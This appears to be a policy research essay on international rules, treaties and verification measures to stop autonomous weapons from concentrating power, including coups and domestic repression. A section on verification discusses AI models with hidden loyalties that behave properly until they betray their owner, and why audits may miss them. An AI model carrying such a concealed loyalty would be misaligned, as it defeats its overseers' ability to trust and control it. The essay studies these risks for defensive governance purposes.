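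These obstacles affect rules against power concentration unevenly. A rule on who must approve an order applies to people and offices, so negotiators could avoid some of the trouble of defining autonomy. But the military objection becomes stronger. One of the main attractions of autonomous weapons for an army is that one person can operate hundreds of them, and a cap per commander would take that away. A competent army would lose much less from a ban on indiscriminate attacks.

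Sauer nevertheless thinks that regulation is in the great powers' own interest. Software is easy to copy and steal, and much of the innovation comes from companies and universities, so no army can expect to keep its lead. This is a better argument for limits on the weapons themselves than for limits on command, because a president who worries about foreign drones gains nothing directly from sharing control of his own.

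### What the new CCW mandate could carry

The GGE must now examine how existing humanitarian law applies, which measures would help states follow it, and whether states need to codify or develop it. Multi-person authorisation could perhaps be one of those measures. A second officer who reviews a large operation may notice that the target list includes a hospital, and the same officer could refuse to help surround a parliament. A delegation could therefore propose the rule as a precaution to protect civilians, without mentioning coups. No government has done so, and any party could block such a proposal.

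A clause against using autonomous weapons on a state's own legislature or citizens would be much harder to fit into this mandate. Negotiators would have to treat it as a development of humanitarian law, even though it would mostly apply outside armed conflict. The convention's text probably allows such a protocol, but a state that resisted the word "negotiate" would be unlikely to let the group discuss policing.

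Article 8 of the CCW offers a way around the GGE. Any party may propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the 128 parties (65) agrees, the UN must call a conference open to all states. By August 2026, more than 70 states, including 66 parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). If all 66 parties turned their general statements into formal requests, there would be one more than the majority required. Many of these states had taken this position only recently, as their number rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week in March, according to WILPF's *Celebrating Feminists’ Voices, Inspiring Global Peace*.

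States could convene a conference under Article 8, but that might not remove the veto. The article requires them to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could therefore argue that a new protocol also needs consensus.

### Votes in the General Assembly

No single state can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes each autumn, and the full Assembly normally votes on the committee's texts in December.

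| Text | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, full Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Military AI, full Assembly, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command, full Assembly, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The 2025 figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the text on autonomous weapons that year, and China, Poland and Turkey were among those that abstained. The same countries except Burundi opposed the 2026 text in October 2026. News reports up to early December do not mention a full Assembly vote on it.

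Support barely changed between 2025 and 2026, although the request became stronger. In 2025 the Assembly asked the CCW's parties to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations", as the United Nations draft put it. In 2026 the committee called on them to move to negotiations on an instrument. The 163 states that voted in favour may not all want a treaty, since a state can want negotiations and still prefer a non-binding result.

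The 2025 text on nuclear weapons comes closest to a rule on command. In it, the Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of the systems through which governments command their nuclear forces, including any that use AI. The text received 49 fewer votes than the one on military AI, and Britain, France, Russia and the United States opposed it. Britain, France and the United States have publicly committed themselves to human control over nuclear launches, so they may have objected instead to the text's reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, or to the idea that other countries could make demands about their command systems. If the second explanation is right, they would probably also resist an international rule on who commands their drones.

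General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but they can lead to treaties that do. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty at a UN conference. Supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later with 154 votes in favour. In December 2016 the Assembly voted to convene a conference on banning nuclear weapons, and 122 states adopted a treaty the following July. China later joined the arms trade treaty, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban.

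The Assembly can discuss human rights and policing as well as war, because its remit covers anything within the UN Charter. A conference it convened could start from the GGE's elements and add rules on command and domestic use. But rules on policing would probably lose some of the 163 supporters.

### A treaty among willing states

A group of governments can also negotiate a treaty outside the UN. States banned landmines and cluster munitions this way after the CCW's parties had not agreed to ban them. In 1996 the parties tightened their protocol on mines without prohibiting them. That October Canada invited other governments to sign a ban by the end of the following year, and 122 did so in December 1997. At the CCW's 2006 review conference, states declined to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, so Norway began separate talks in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a treaty in May 2008.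 The rules of both final conferences allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single country could block the text.

The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, but members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and members of the cluster-munition treaty have destroyed nearly 1.5 million munitions. Open trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped. The treaties also seem to have influenced countries that did not join. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the Gulf War of 1991, and its last manufacturer of cluster bombs ended production in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate.

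The war in Ukraine showed how much this restraint depended on circumstances. Russia laid mines there on a huge scale. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty.

Whether this model would work against power concentration depends on which form of concentration a treaty addresses. Between states, the countries that stay out matter most. If two rivals each have 10,000 autonomous drones and only one joins a treaty that caps each member at 2,000, the other will have five times as many. Giving up landmines had no comparable effect, since a mine helps to defend territory but is little use for coercing a distant country. Nihon Jiji Shimbun similarly argues that a protocol without China, Russia and North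 Korea would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

A treaty on the domestic use of autonomous weapons can be useful even if the great powers don't join. If Uruguay promised not to use such weapons against its own parliament, the promise would protect Uruguayans whether or not the United States had made it too. It would not weaken Uruguay against a neighbour, because it would not limit what the army could do to an invader. Rules on domestic use therefore suit a treaty among willing states much better than caps do. Multi-person authorisation falls somewhere between the two, since it may slow an army fighting an opponent without the same rule.

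There are still two serious gaps. The governments most likely to use autonomous weapons against their people could stay out, as they could from any treaty. A ruler in a member state might also buy the weapons from suppliers in countries that haven't joined. The United States, Russia and Israel all make autonomous weapons or drones that could become autonomous, and all three voted against the 2026 resolution. The mine treaty reduced the number of sellers partly because mines have no civilian use. Export bans among members would probably have less effect on drones, because drones also have civilian uses.

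Withdrawal is another weakness. A member may leave the mine treaty on six months' notice, unless it is at war when that period ends. Under the same rule, a president who planned to stay in office illegally could give notice in the spring and be out of the treaty by the autumn election. A treaty on domestic use could require several years' notice or the legislature's consent before a withdrawal took effect, which would delay a president who still cared about appearing lawful.

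### Declarations, summits and regional commitments

Non-binding texts are quicker to agree on, and they sometimes cover command in more detail than the draft treaties do. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed, though China and Russia have not. Endorsing states promise, among other things, that senior officials will oversee the development and use of AI in high-consequence applications, including weapons. This makes sense as a safeguard against careless subordinates, but it offers no protection if the senior officials themselves plan to misuse the weapons.

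The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in the same month. China endorsed the statement from the first summit, in The Hague, but not the one from the 2024 summit in Seoul. More than 60 countries, including the United States, supported the Seoul statement. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries endorsed the *Pathways to Action*, according to Hiebert. The United States, China, Russia and Israel were not among them.

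The *Pathways* drew on an expert commission, which recommended that people remain responsible for a military AI system throughout its life and that governments never let AI authorise a nuclear strike. Hiebert thinks middle powers should go ahead with a code of conduct without the military powers, so that it is ready when those powers come to see its value. Middle powers could include rules on command, which their own armies could adopt immediately. But a government that endorsed the code and then ignored it would face no penalty.

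An older commitment addresses the problem much more directly. In 1994 the members of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including the United States and Russia, adopted a code of conduct on their armed forces. They promised democratic political control of the military, paramilitary forces, internal security forces and police. They also agreed not to tolerate forces that do not answer to the constitutional authorities, and not to use their armed forces to limit people's peaceful and lawful exercise of their rights.

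This code shows that states, including Russia, have accepted international commitments on who commands their forces and how they use them at home. But they did so in the unusually hopeful years after the Cold War, and the code is not legally binding. Russia's later treatment of its own protesters suggests that the code does little to restrain a determined government. States that want rules on autonomous forces could still propose extending the code to armed machines, and could argue that this would only apply an existing promise to new equipment. The OSCE now has 57 members and decides by consensus, so Russia could block this proposal too.

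### Talks between the United States and China

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover two of the largest autonomous forces and could do more to limit power between states than a treaty among a hundred smaller countries. In a modest precedent, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. During the week of the Review Conference two years later, American officials said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to Antena 3. This led to no commitment in Geneva, where the United States still hesitated to accept a binding treaty.

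The two governments also disagree about international rules on AI in general. The Russian outlet CNews reported that at the Security Council in September 2026, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation. Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else and intended to stay ahead. A government with that aim may accept measures to prevent accidents, but it has little reason to accept equal limits on the size of autonomous forces.

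China and the United States would find it even harder to agree on rules about domestic command. China's army is formally the armed force of the Communist Party, and Xi Jinping heads the commission that directs it. A rule placing the constitution above any party or leader in the command of autonomous weapons would contradict the basis of that system. A US president would probably consider a foreign government's questions about his powers as commander-in-chief to be interference.

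### Whether states have raised coups or repression

States have complained about concentrated power over AI, but mostly outside the discussions on weapons. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. According to CNews, its sponsors said it was important to prevent a few companies and states from monopolising AI, and Western governments objected particularly to the provisions on sharing technology. The resolution expressly excludes military uses. In the same month, Russia's delegates in Geneva were resisting negotiations on autonomous weapons, the military technology that could give a few states the most power over others.

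China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said in September that "some major powers" wanted to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and digital hegemony. He was complaining about power between states, and China would presumably not make the same complaint about power within a state.

Accounts of the CCW and First Committee meetings of 2025 and 2026 do not mention any state warning that autonomous weapons could help someone carry out a coup or free a ruler from depending on soldiers. Those accounts summarise most speeches in a line or leave them out, so they may have omitted a delegation's remarks on the subject. The clearest warning at the UN about machines that never stage coups came from Heyns, who spoke as an independent expert, not for a government.

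Governments have an obvious reason to avoid this subject, since a diplomat who said that soldiers might refuse the president's orders and machines would not would be publicly discussing the loyalty of her own country's army. Some leaders may even see the machines' obedience as an advantage. Researchers at Georgetown University studied thousands of the Chinese army's procurement requests and suggested that it is pursuing automation partly because political leaders distrust its officers, according to Hiebert. More than half of the army's top officers have lost their posts since 2022. The researchers are inferring a motive, and China has other reasons to automate, including competition with the United States. But if they are right, a rule requiring several officers to agree to the machines' use would restore the reliance on officers that China's leaders are trying to escape.

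## Verification, and why a government would accept limits on itself

A government that agrees to divide command of its armed drones among several people will want to know that its rivals have done the same. Its own parliament and judges will want to know that the government has kept to the agreement, because they are among the people such a rule would protect.

Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Under some of the others, states only consult each other or report on themselves. The strictest agreements give an independent body access. States concluded 17 of these in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues think the most durable inspection systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating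 and no other way to discover it.

Weapons bans can hold without inspectors. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) points out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. But armies gave up little by accepting those bans, and autonomous weapons are much more valuable to them.

*AI Verification* (2021) quotes a practical standard set by the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze. Under it, verification should reveal any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator its benefit. That might mean discovering thousands of hidden drones within months when two armies face each other, but it might mean discovering 300 within hours in a capital city.

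| What to check | What is visible | Method | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of armed machines | Vehicles, weapon mounts, depots, factories | Declarations, on-site counts, satellites | Where forces are and how many are ready |
| Whether they attack autonomously | Speed of reaction, size of attack, wreckage | Forensics, sealed records of attacks | Tactics, sensors, control software |
| Who can command them | Keys, consoles, records of orders | Sealed logs, witnessed trials | Command structure and ways to disrupt it |
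| Hidden loyalties | Behaviour in tests; internal workings and training data, if the owner allows access | Software audits, comparison with an approved copy | The software and its weaknesses |

### Counting machines

The best model for counting weapons is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed in 1990. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 heavy artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*. Article VI also limited any single country to about a third of the two alliances' combined total, which for tanks was 13,300. That limit is a useful precedent for preventing the concentration of power between states because it restricted each country's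 share regardless of its allies.

Members declared their holdings and had to give 90 days' notice before changing their national maximums. They had 40 months to get below the ceilings. Foreign inspectors could watch them destroy or convert the surplus, and the host could not refuse. The treaty required fences around storage depots to be at least 1.5 metres high with no more than three gates, presumably so that inspectors could keep track of what left.

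From 1992 to 2008, members cut more than 52,000 weapons and carried out about 6,000 inspections. In January 2007, Russia reported 23,266 weapons in the limited categories; it was allowed 28,216.

The treaty collapsed for political reasons. Its members agreed an updated version in 1999, but NATO countries would not ratify it until Russia kept its promises to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova. In December 2007 Russia suspended its participation, which the treaty did not allow, and stopped sharing data and accepting inspections. The United States stopped sharing data with Russia in 2011. Russia's withdrawal took effect in November 2023, during its war against Ukraine, and the NATO members suspended the treaty a month later. A ruler preparing to use autonomous weapons could end inspections just as easily, but doing so would at least warn others.

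The CFE Treaty also had a gap, because its counting rules largely exempted armoured troop carriers belonging to internal security forces. A similar exemption for police drones would let a president keep the machines he needed to surround parliament.

Large armed robots would suit this kind of system because their bomb bays, machine guns and under-wing attachment points are visible from outside (Altmann, *Verification Is Possible*, 2024). Small drones are much easier to hide. About 1,800 half-metre drones fit in one shipping container, so a state with a limit of 2,000 could double its fleet by hiding two containers. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann expect intelligence agencies to notice any violation large enough to threaten another state's security. That is plausible for an invasion force, but a force for besieging one building could be far smaller and so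 harder to detect.

### Why autonomy is harder to verify

The same drone can run software that waits for an operator's command or software that chooses targets itself. Altmann expects armed forces to reject software inspections as much too intrusive. Even if they accepted an inspection, they could upload different software soon after the inspectors left.

Inspectors have had to distinguish between weapons that look the same from outside before. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. There is no comparable physical measurement for what AI software will do.

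Investigators can still look for evidence after an attack. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking for reactions that are too fast for a person, hundreds of drones adapting to events at once, and wreckage with no means of receiving commands. He thinks a drone without a specialised AI chip probably was not autonomous. But many drones can fly together on programmed routes, and military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. At Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned what the drone was looking for only because its module was unencrypted.

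Gubrud and Altmann propose a more systematic method for remotely operated weapons:

1. The control console records each attack, including what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The weapon keeps its own record.
2. The state keeps these records. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores only the time and a hash of each record. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
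3. An international organisation collects the hashes during inspections.
4. Months later, when the information no longer helps an enemy, the organisation asks for the full record of a particular attack. It computes the hash again, and a mismatch reveals tampering.

The command time recorded at the console must be earlier than the firing time recorded on the weapon, because a human command cannot have caused a shot that came before it. Altmann thinks the system would cost little, since armies already record their remotely controlled attacks. He acknowledges that researchers still have to study how states might cheat, and to develop rules for drones that destroy themselves when they attack.

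### Who can give the orders

The same records could show how many people approved an operation. If a rule required nine approvals, each record could include nine identities. Gubrud and Altmann do not propose this. They want operators and commanders to hold physical keys without which the weapon will not work, but the operator and the commander may be the same person, because they want proof only that a human made the decision.

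Their log records attacks, so drones that hovered over parliament without firing would leave no record. A log intended to prevent a seizure of power would have to start earlier, with orders to deploy. It would also need to reach people outside the chain of command quickly, since the leader of a successful coup could later refuse to hand over the records. One possibility is to send the hash of every large deployment order to the legislature immediately. Members could not read the order, but they would know that someone had issued it and could demand an explanation. But a foreign spy who saw a sudden burst of hashes might guess that an offensive was coming.

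Random checks are much better at detecting repeated violations than a single one. Suppose an army carries out 100,000 operations and breaks the rules in 1 per cent of them. If inspectors examine 300 at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. But if the only violation is an order to surround parliament, the chance of finding it falls to 0.3 per cent.

Inspectors would therefore need to act on specific suspicions. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) concludes that the depth of access and the events that trigger an inspection matter most when states are likely to cheat. But a right to inspect is little use if governments are reluctant to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows its members to demand "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place.

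Inspectors could also test the approval rule directly by choosing 20 drones, having the crew send a deployment order with eight of the nine required keys, and checking whether the drones stay on the ground. If they did, the trial would show that the rule works for orders sent in the usual way. It would not rule out a hidden maintenance password that bypasses the rule, or show whether one person had collected all nine keys. Foreign inspectors might also learn from the trial how to disrupt the command system, so a government might prefer inspectors appointed by its own legislature.

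### Looking for hidden loyalties

Secret loyalties are probably the hardest to verify, because the machines may behave properly until they are meant to betray their apparent owner. Audit experiments in 2025 suggested that queries alone are not enough to find a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, agree, but warn that methods for examining a model's internal workings and training data are also underdeveloped. They add that present AI models lack the abilities needed for the most sophisticated secret loyalties.

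Hashes would also partly solve the problem of software being swapped after an inspection. Once auditors approve a model, officials can sign its hash, and inspectors can check periodically that the deployed copy matches. This works only if the inspectors trust the equipment that reads the file. A matching hash also proves only that nobody has altered the approved model, so if the auditors missed a secret loyalty, every copy will have it.

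A full audit would expose more than any of the other checks. An enemy with a copy of a drone's software could search for camouflage that confuses it. Fujimoto and Benz want states to agree in advance on which parts inspectors may see, such as code, training data or logs. States would probably insist on auditing their own software. If they do, the auditors must be independent of both the ruler and the supplier.

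### Shared tests and technical definitions

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that terms such as "meaningful human control" are too vague to test. They would require extra oversight for a military system that meets both of these criteria:

- It depends on machine learning or other AI methods that create particular risks, such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably or performing worse in unfamiliar places.
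- Its AI contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a person supervises it.

The Harpy, a radar-seeking weapon from the 1980s, would not meet the criteria because its tracking functions are simple and predictable. A program that advised a commander on targets could meet them even if it fired no weapons itself.

The case for such rules is that engineers can measure a weapon's behaviour. A weapon validated only in temperate Europe may perform badly in the tropics, and a shared standard could specify how large a drop in performance is acceptable. Governments would agree on the tests but have their own staff run them, so they would not have to reveal sensitive details. Simmons-Edler and colleagues prefer a standing voluntary forum to a fixed treaty because the forum could revise its standards as the technology changed.

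Governments that test their own weapons have an incentive to be lenient. The forum could coordinate audits, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not explain how auditors would overcome the secrecy that makes national testing attractive to governments. They also do not discuss power concentration. A weapon that passed their tests would identify targets more reliably, which would also make it more useful to a ruler planning a coup. But negotiators could add a test of whether a weapon rejects an order that too few people have approved.

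Another of their proposals bears more directly on rulers. They would ban AI systems that give orders to human soldiers, mainly because such systems make mistakes and people trust them too much. They also warn that these systems could suppress dissent. A ban would make it harder for a ruler to use AI to replace the officers through whom he commands his troops.

### Why a ruler might sign

Governments usually accept foreign inspectors so that they can inspect their rivals. Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control* argues that the major powers have little incentive to limit weapons with so much strategic value. A leader has even less incentive to accept a rule on domestic command, because he would be giving up his own power. Three motives might still persuade him.

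**Fear of becoming the victim.** A president who could use autonomous weapons to stay in office may also fear that a general or a rival will use them against him. In a simple model, he accepts a limit on everyone if

q × L > p × G

where q is the chance that someone uses the weapons against him, L is what he would lose, p is the chance that he would use them to keep power, and G is what he would gain. Let L and G both be 100. If q is 10 per cent and p is 5 per cent, he signs. If he already plans to ignore an election defeat and p is 60 per cent, he refuses. Fear therefore works best on leaders who are unsure of their future and least on those who most need restraining. Even a frightened leader would prefer a rule that bound only his generals.

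The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg found a similar motive in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), a study of Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia. Politicians who were unsure of winning future elections had more reason to create strong courts, which could protect them in opposition. This supports the argument that fear can lead governments to accept limits, but the study covers only three countries, and its findings about courts may not apply to autonomous weapons.

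A new democracy may accept limits on itself because it fears that its next government will restore dictatorship. Andrew Moravcsik's *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000) examined the negotiations over the European Convention on Human Rights in 1949 and 1950. New democracies such as Italy and West Germany favoured binding enforcement. Britain and most other long-established democracies opposed it, as did Greece and Turkey, which were less democratic. Moravcsik argues that governments give up some freedom of action when they most want to restrict their successors. A government that had just survived a coup might accept rules on autonomous weapons for the same reason, and might have only a few years to do so.

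Governments may be willing to pay for safeguards that prevent unauthorized people from taking control of a rival's weapons. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters took control of President Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase. Later that year, the US Congress approved $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons, partly because of the coup attempt but at least as much because the Soviet Union was breaking up. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that states might insist on their adversaries keeping humans in control of military systems. They worry about machines without compassion, but the same self-interest could lead states to insist on safeguards against one person seizing control of the machines.

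This motive is less dependable than the other two. Foreign governments sometimes want someone else to take control of a rival's army, as the United States and Britain did when they helped overthrow Iran's prime minister in 1953. A government may also reject foreign help with its command system because it suspects spying.

### Evidence from human rights treaties

Human rights treaties also limit what rulers may do at home. Their record suggests that signing one is not reliable evidence of good intentions. James Vreeland (2008) found that dictatorships with several political parties practised more torture than other dictatorships and were also more likely to join the UN Convention against Torture. He thinks that rulers who share some power with other parties face more pressure to make concessions, such as signing the treaty.

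In James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff's 2011 model, a dictator signs the UN Convention Against Torture and then openly violates it to show opponents how far he will go to stay in power. They found that authoritarian governments that signed survived longer and faced less opposition, though this does not prove that signing helped them survive. Their work suggests that a treaty on autonomous weapons could also attract rulers who intend to break it.

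Evidence from the International Criminal Court is more encouraging about governments' willingness to limit themselves. Beth Simmons and Allison Danner (2010) compared countries that joined the court with those that did not. Countries with recent civil violence and weak domestic accountability joined readily, although their leaders were among those most at risk of prosecution. Membership was associated with tentative steps towards peace in these countries. Simmons and Danner conclude that leaders used the court to make promises that their own institutions could not make credible. Leaders may also have expected the court to pursue rebels instead of them, which would fit the fear motive better.

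Studies of compliance disagree partly because they measure abuses differently. Oona Hathaway (2002) compared 166 countries over nearly 40 years and found that countries that had ratified human rights treaties often behaved no better than the others, and sometimes worse. But Christopher Fariss later argued that monitors had become stricter over time, so that similar abuses received worse scores in recent years. After correcting for this, he found that ratification was associated with better behaviour.

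In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons found that human rights treaties had the strongest effects in countries that were partly democratic or in transition, where citizens had both a reason to invoke a treaty and some freedom to do so. In stable dictatorships, people had little opportunity to use a treaty in court or in protests. Rules on autonomous weapons would probably follow the same pattern, so it would be worth getting transitional governments to adopt them early.

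A government that bans torture has to restrain its police every day, whereas engineers can build an approval rule into every drone. A later ruler would have to find people to remove that rule. This would make the government's promise harder to break quickly, but only if officials outside the ruler's control would notice the change.

### The African Union's rules on coups

The African Union has gone unusually far in regulating how people may take or keep power. Its rules do not mention autonomous weapons, so applying them to such weapons is an analogy, not a research finding.

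In 2000, African governments agreed to suspend any government that came to power unconstitutionally. Their definition covered military coups, rebellions and incumbents who refuse to leave after losing a free election. A 2007 charter added constitutional changes that undermine the democratic transfer of power.

Studies published before the latest wave of coups were fairly positive. Jonathan Powell, Trace Lasley and Rebecca Schiel (2016) examined African coups from 1950 to 2014 and found that they became less common after the organisation adopted its policy. Jacob Wobig (2015) also linked such regional rules to fewer coup attempts. But after the Cold War, coups were becoming rarer in much of the world and African countries were holding more elections, so the effect of the rules is hard to isolate.

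Between 2020 and 2023, soldiers took power in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon. The African Union (AU) suspended all six countries, so it was still applying its policy, but the threat of suspension had not stopped the soldiers. Coup leaders can also outlast a suspension. The AU readmitted Egypt in 2014 and Gabon in 2025, each after its coup leader had won a presidential election, although AU rules bar coup leaders from standing in such elections.

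Enforcement against incumbents has been weaker. The AU suspended Côte d'Ivoire in 2010 when President Laurent Gbagbo refused to accept defeat, but it has generally tolerated leaders who changed the constitution to stay in office. This fits the fear motive, because the presidents who apply the rules have more to fear from soldiers than from one another. In a treaty on autonomous weapons, they would probably accept limits on generals more readily than limits on themselves. A ban on surrounding a parliament with armed machines would be harder to apply selectively, because it would apply no matter who gave the order.

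In January 2017, West African governments sent troops into the Gambia after President Yahya Jammeh lost an election and refused to give up power. He left the country within days. The head of his army had said his soldiers would not fight the intervention force. If Jammeh had commanded autonomous weapons that only he controlled, he might have held out, and his neighbours would have had to decide whether enforcing the election result was worth a war.

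## Campaigns, military practice and company limits

Governments also avoid some weapons because of norms, which are shared expectations about how a responsible state behaves. Norms can exist without a treaty, but they have no inspectors to check whether states follow them. They can come from campaigners who persuade governments, from the habits of armed forces, or from companies that refuse certain work.

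In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how norms can spread through persuasion. Campaigners win over a few governments at a time. Once roughly a third of states accept a norm, others tend to follow quickly, partly to protect their reputations, and eventually officials obey it out of habit. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel mines in May 1997, and about twice as many signed the treaty that December. But Finnemore and Sikkink add that a norm achieves little without the states whose behaviour it has to change. Far more than a third of states voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons in October 2026, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not vote for them.

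Military habits can create a norm without anyone arguing for it. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss proposed in 2018 that armies set standards of acceptable behaviour through how they develop, test and use weapons. If crews regularly approve whatever an air-defence system recommends, that may become what people ordinarily mean by human control. Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International raised a similar worry in November 2026, urging states to act before autonomous weapons "become entrenched in military practice", Human Rights Watch reported.

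### How campaigners describe the problem

Stop Killer Robots argues that autonomous weapons reduce people to data, which it calls digital dehumanisation. The ICRC bases its case mainly on the harm that attacks do to people, and in October 2023 its president and the UN secretary-general jointly called for a treaty by 2026. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, has emphasised mass killing and the spread of cheap weapons, notably in the film *Slaughterbots*.

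The institute has come closest to addressing rulers' use of autonomous weapons against their own people. Its 2015 open letter, signed by thousands of AI and robotics researchers, listed "subduing populations" among the tasks that suit these weapons and predicted that dictators would acquire them to control their people. But the letter called only for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and proposed no limit on who may command other autonomous weapons.

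Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, thinks the field neglects important risks. Its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* argues that the largest organisations focus mostly on humanitarian issues, and that the few people who study other dangers receive even less money. It also claims that a formal ban, the remedy campaigners propose most often, is "not the most tractable solution". The report recommends that donors instead support research and confidence-building measures, which are modest steps, such as exchanging information, that reduce mistrust between rivals. It suggests starting with the states most likely to use the weapons, possibly two at a time.

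The campaigns' statements fit the claim that they focus on humanitarian concerns. The failure to agree on treaty negotiations in November 2026 also supports the doubts about a ban, although talks between Washington and Beijing have produced no commitment on autonomous weapons either. But Founders Pledge is mainly concerned with the neglected dangers of great-power war, nuclear instability and a military race in AI. A donor who followed its advice might leave coups and repression as neglected as before.

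Confidence-building measures would also need some adapting. They help when two governments misread each other, but a president who surrounds parliament is acting deliberately. Each government could publish who may authorise a large autonomous operation and how many approvals it requires, though Founders Pledge does not propose this. Foreign governments would learn something about the risk of unauthorised attacks, and the country's own legislators could cite the published rule.

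### Should campaigns talk about concentrated power?

The main argument for adding this message is that it could attract people the humanitarian one does not reach. Constitutional lawyers may care more about who can give orders in the capital than about target recognition. Officers may dislike machines that make their consent unnecessary. Conservatives who distrust central government may listen to a warning about a president's private army even if they would ignore one about algorithmic bias. Some newspapers already describe the subject this way. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026) treated a contract dispute about military AI as a question about democracy.

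The message could also connect researchers who study AI-enabled coups with campaigners who know the laws of war well. MINT Research's *AI in War and by the Military*, a literature review that covers the work on AI-enabled coups, found that the laws of war appeared only as background in the papers it examined. The campaigners, meanwhile, have written little about coups.

Campaigning against concentration of power as well as harm to civilians might divide the Stop Killer Robots coalition, which wants to ban some autonomous weapons altogether. A rule requiring nine officers to approve a large operation, for example, implies that the operation is acceptable if they agree, and pacifist members may not want to defend that. Members may also disagree about whether a democracy should build autonomous forces to deter a dictatorship, a question they can avoid while the campaign focuses on harm to civilians.

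Governments may take the message as an accusation, and a treaty could lose votes as a result. A diplomat can support protection for civilians without admitting that her own army would attack them, but she would find it harder to support a rule against besieging parliament without seeming to suggest that her president might do it.

Early evidence on conservative allies is discouraging. A Trump-aligned think tank sided with the Pentagon in that same contract dispute (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). But this is one organisation in one dispute, and it may have objected more to the company than to limits on the president.

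### The lesson of landmines

Campaigners have already changed how one weapon, the anti-personnel mine, is described. In the 1980s diplomats mostly treated mines as a military matter, and the CCW's original protocol set rules for how armies should record and place them. Surgeons and aid workers in countries such as Cambodia and Afghanistan saw that mines went on maiming farmers and children long after the soldiers had left. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Doctors, deminers and survivors became experts on a subject previously left to officers, and the debate shifted from how to lay mines properly to whether anyone should lay them.

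The campaign against anti-personnel mines supports the hope that describing an issue in a new way can bring in new allies and move governments within a few years. Its allies included 15 retired American commanders, among them Norman Schwarzkopf, who wrote to President Clinton in 1996 in favour of a ban. An ICRC study of past wars, published the same year, concluded that the mines had limited military value.

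Researchers would find it hard to show that autonomous weapons have little military value, so officers who joined a campaign against concentrated power would need a different argument. They could argue, for example, that an officer's oath to the constitution means little if the president can act without officers. Retired officers could make this argument more safely than serving ones.

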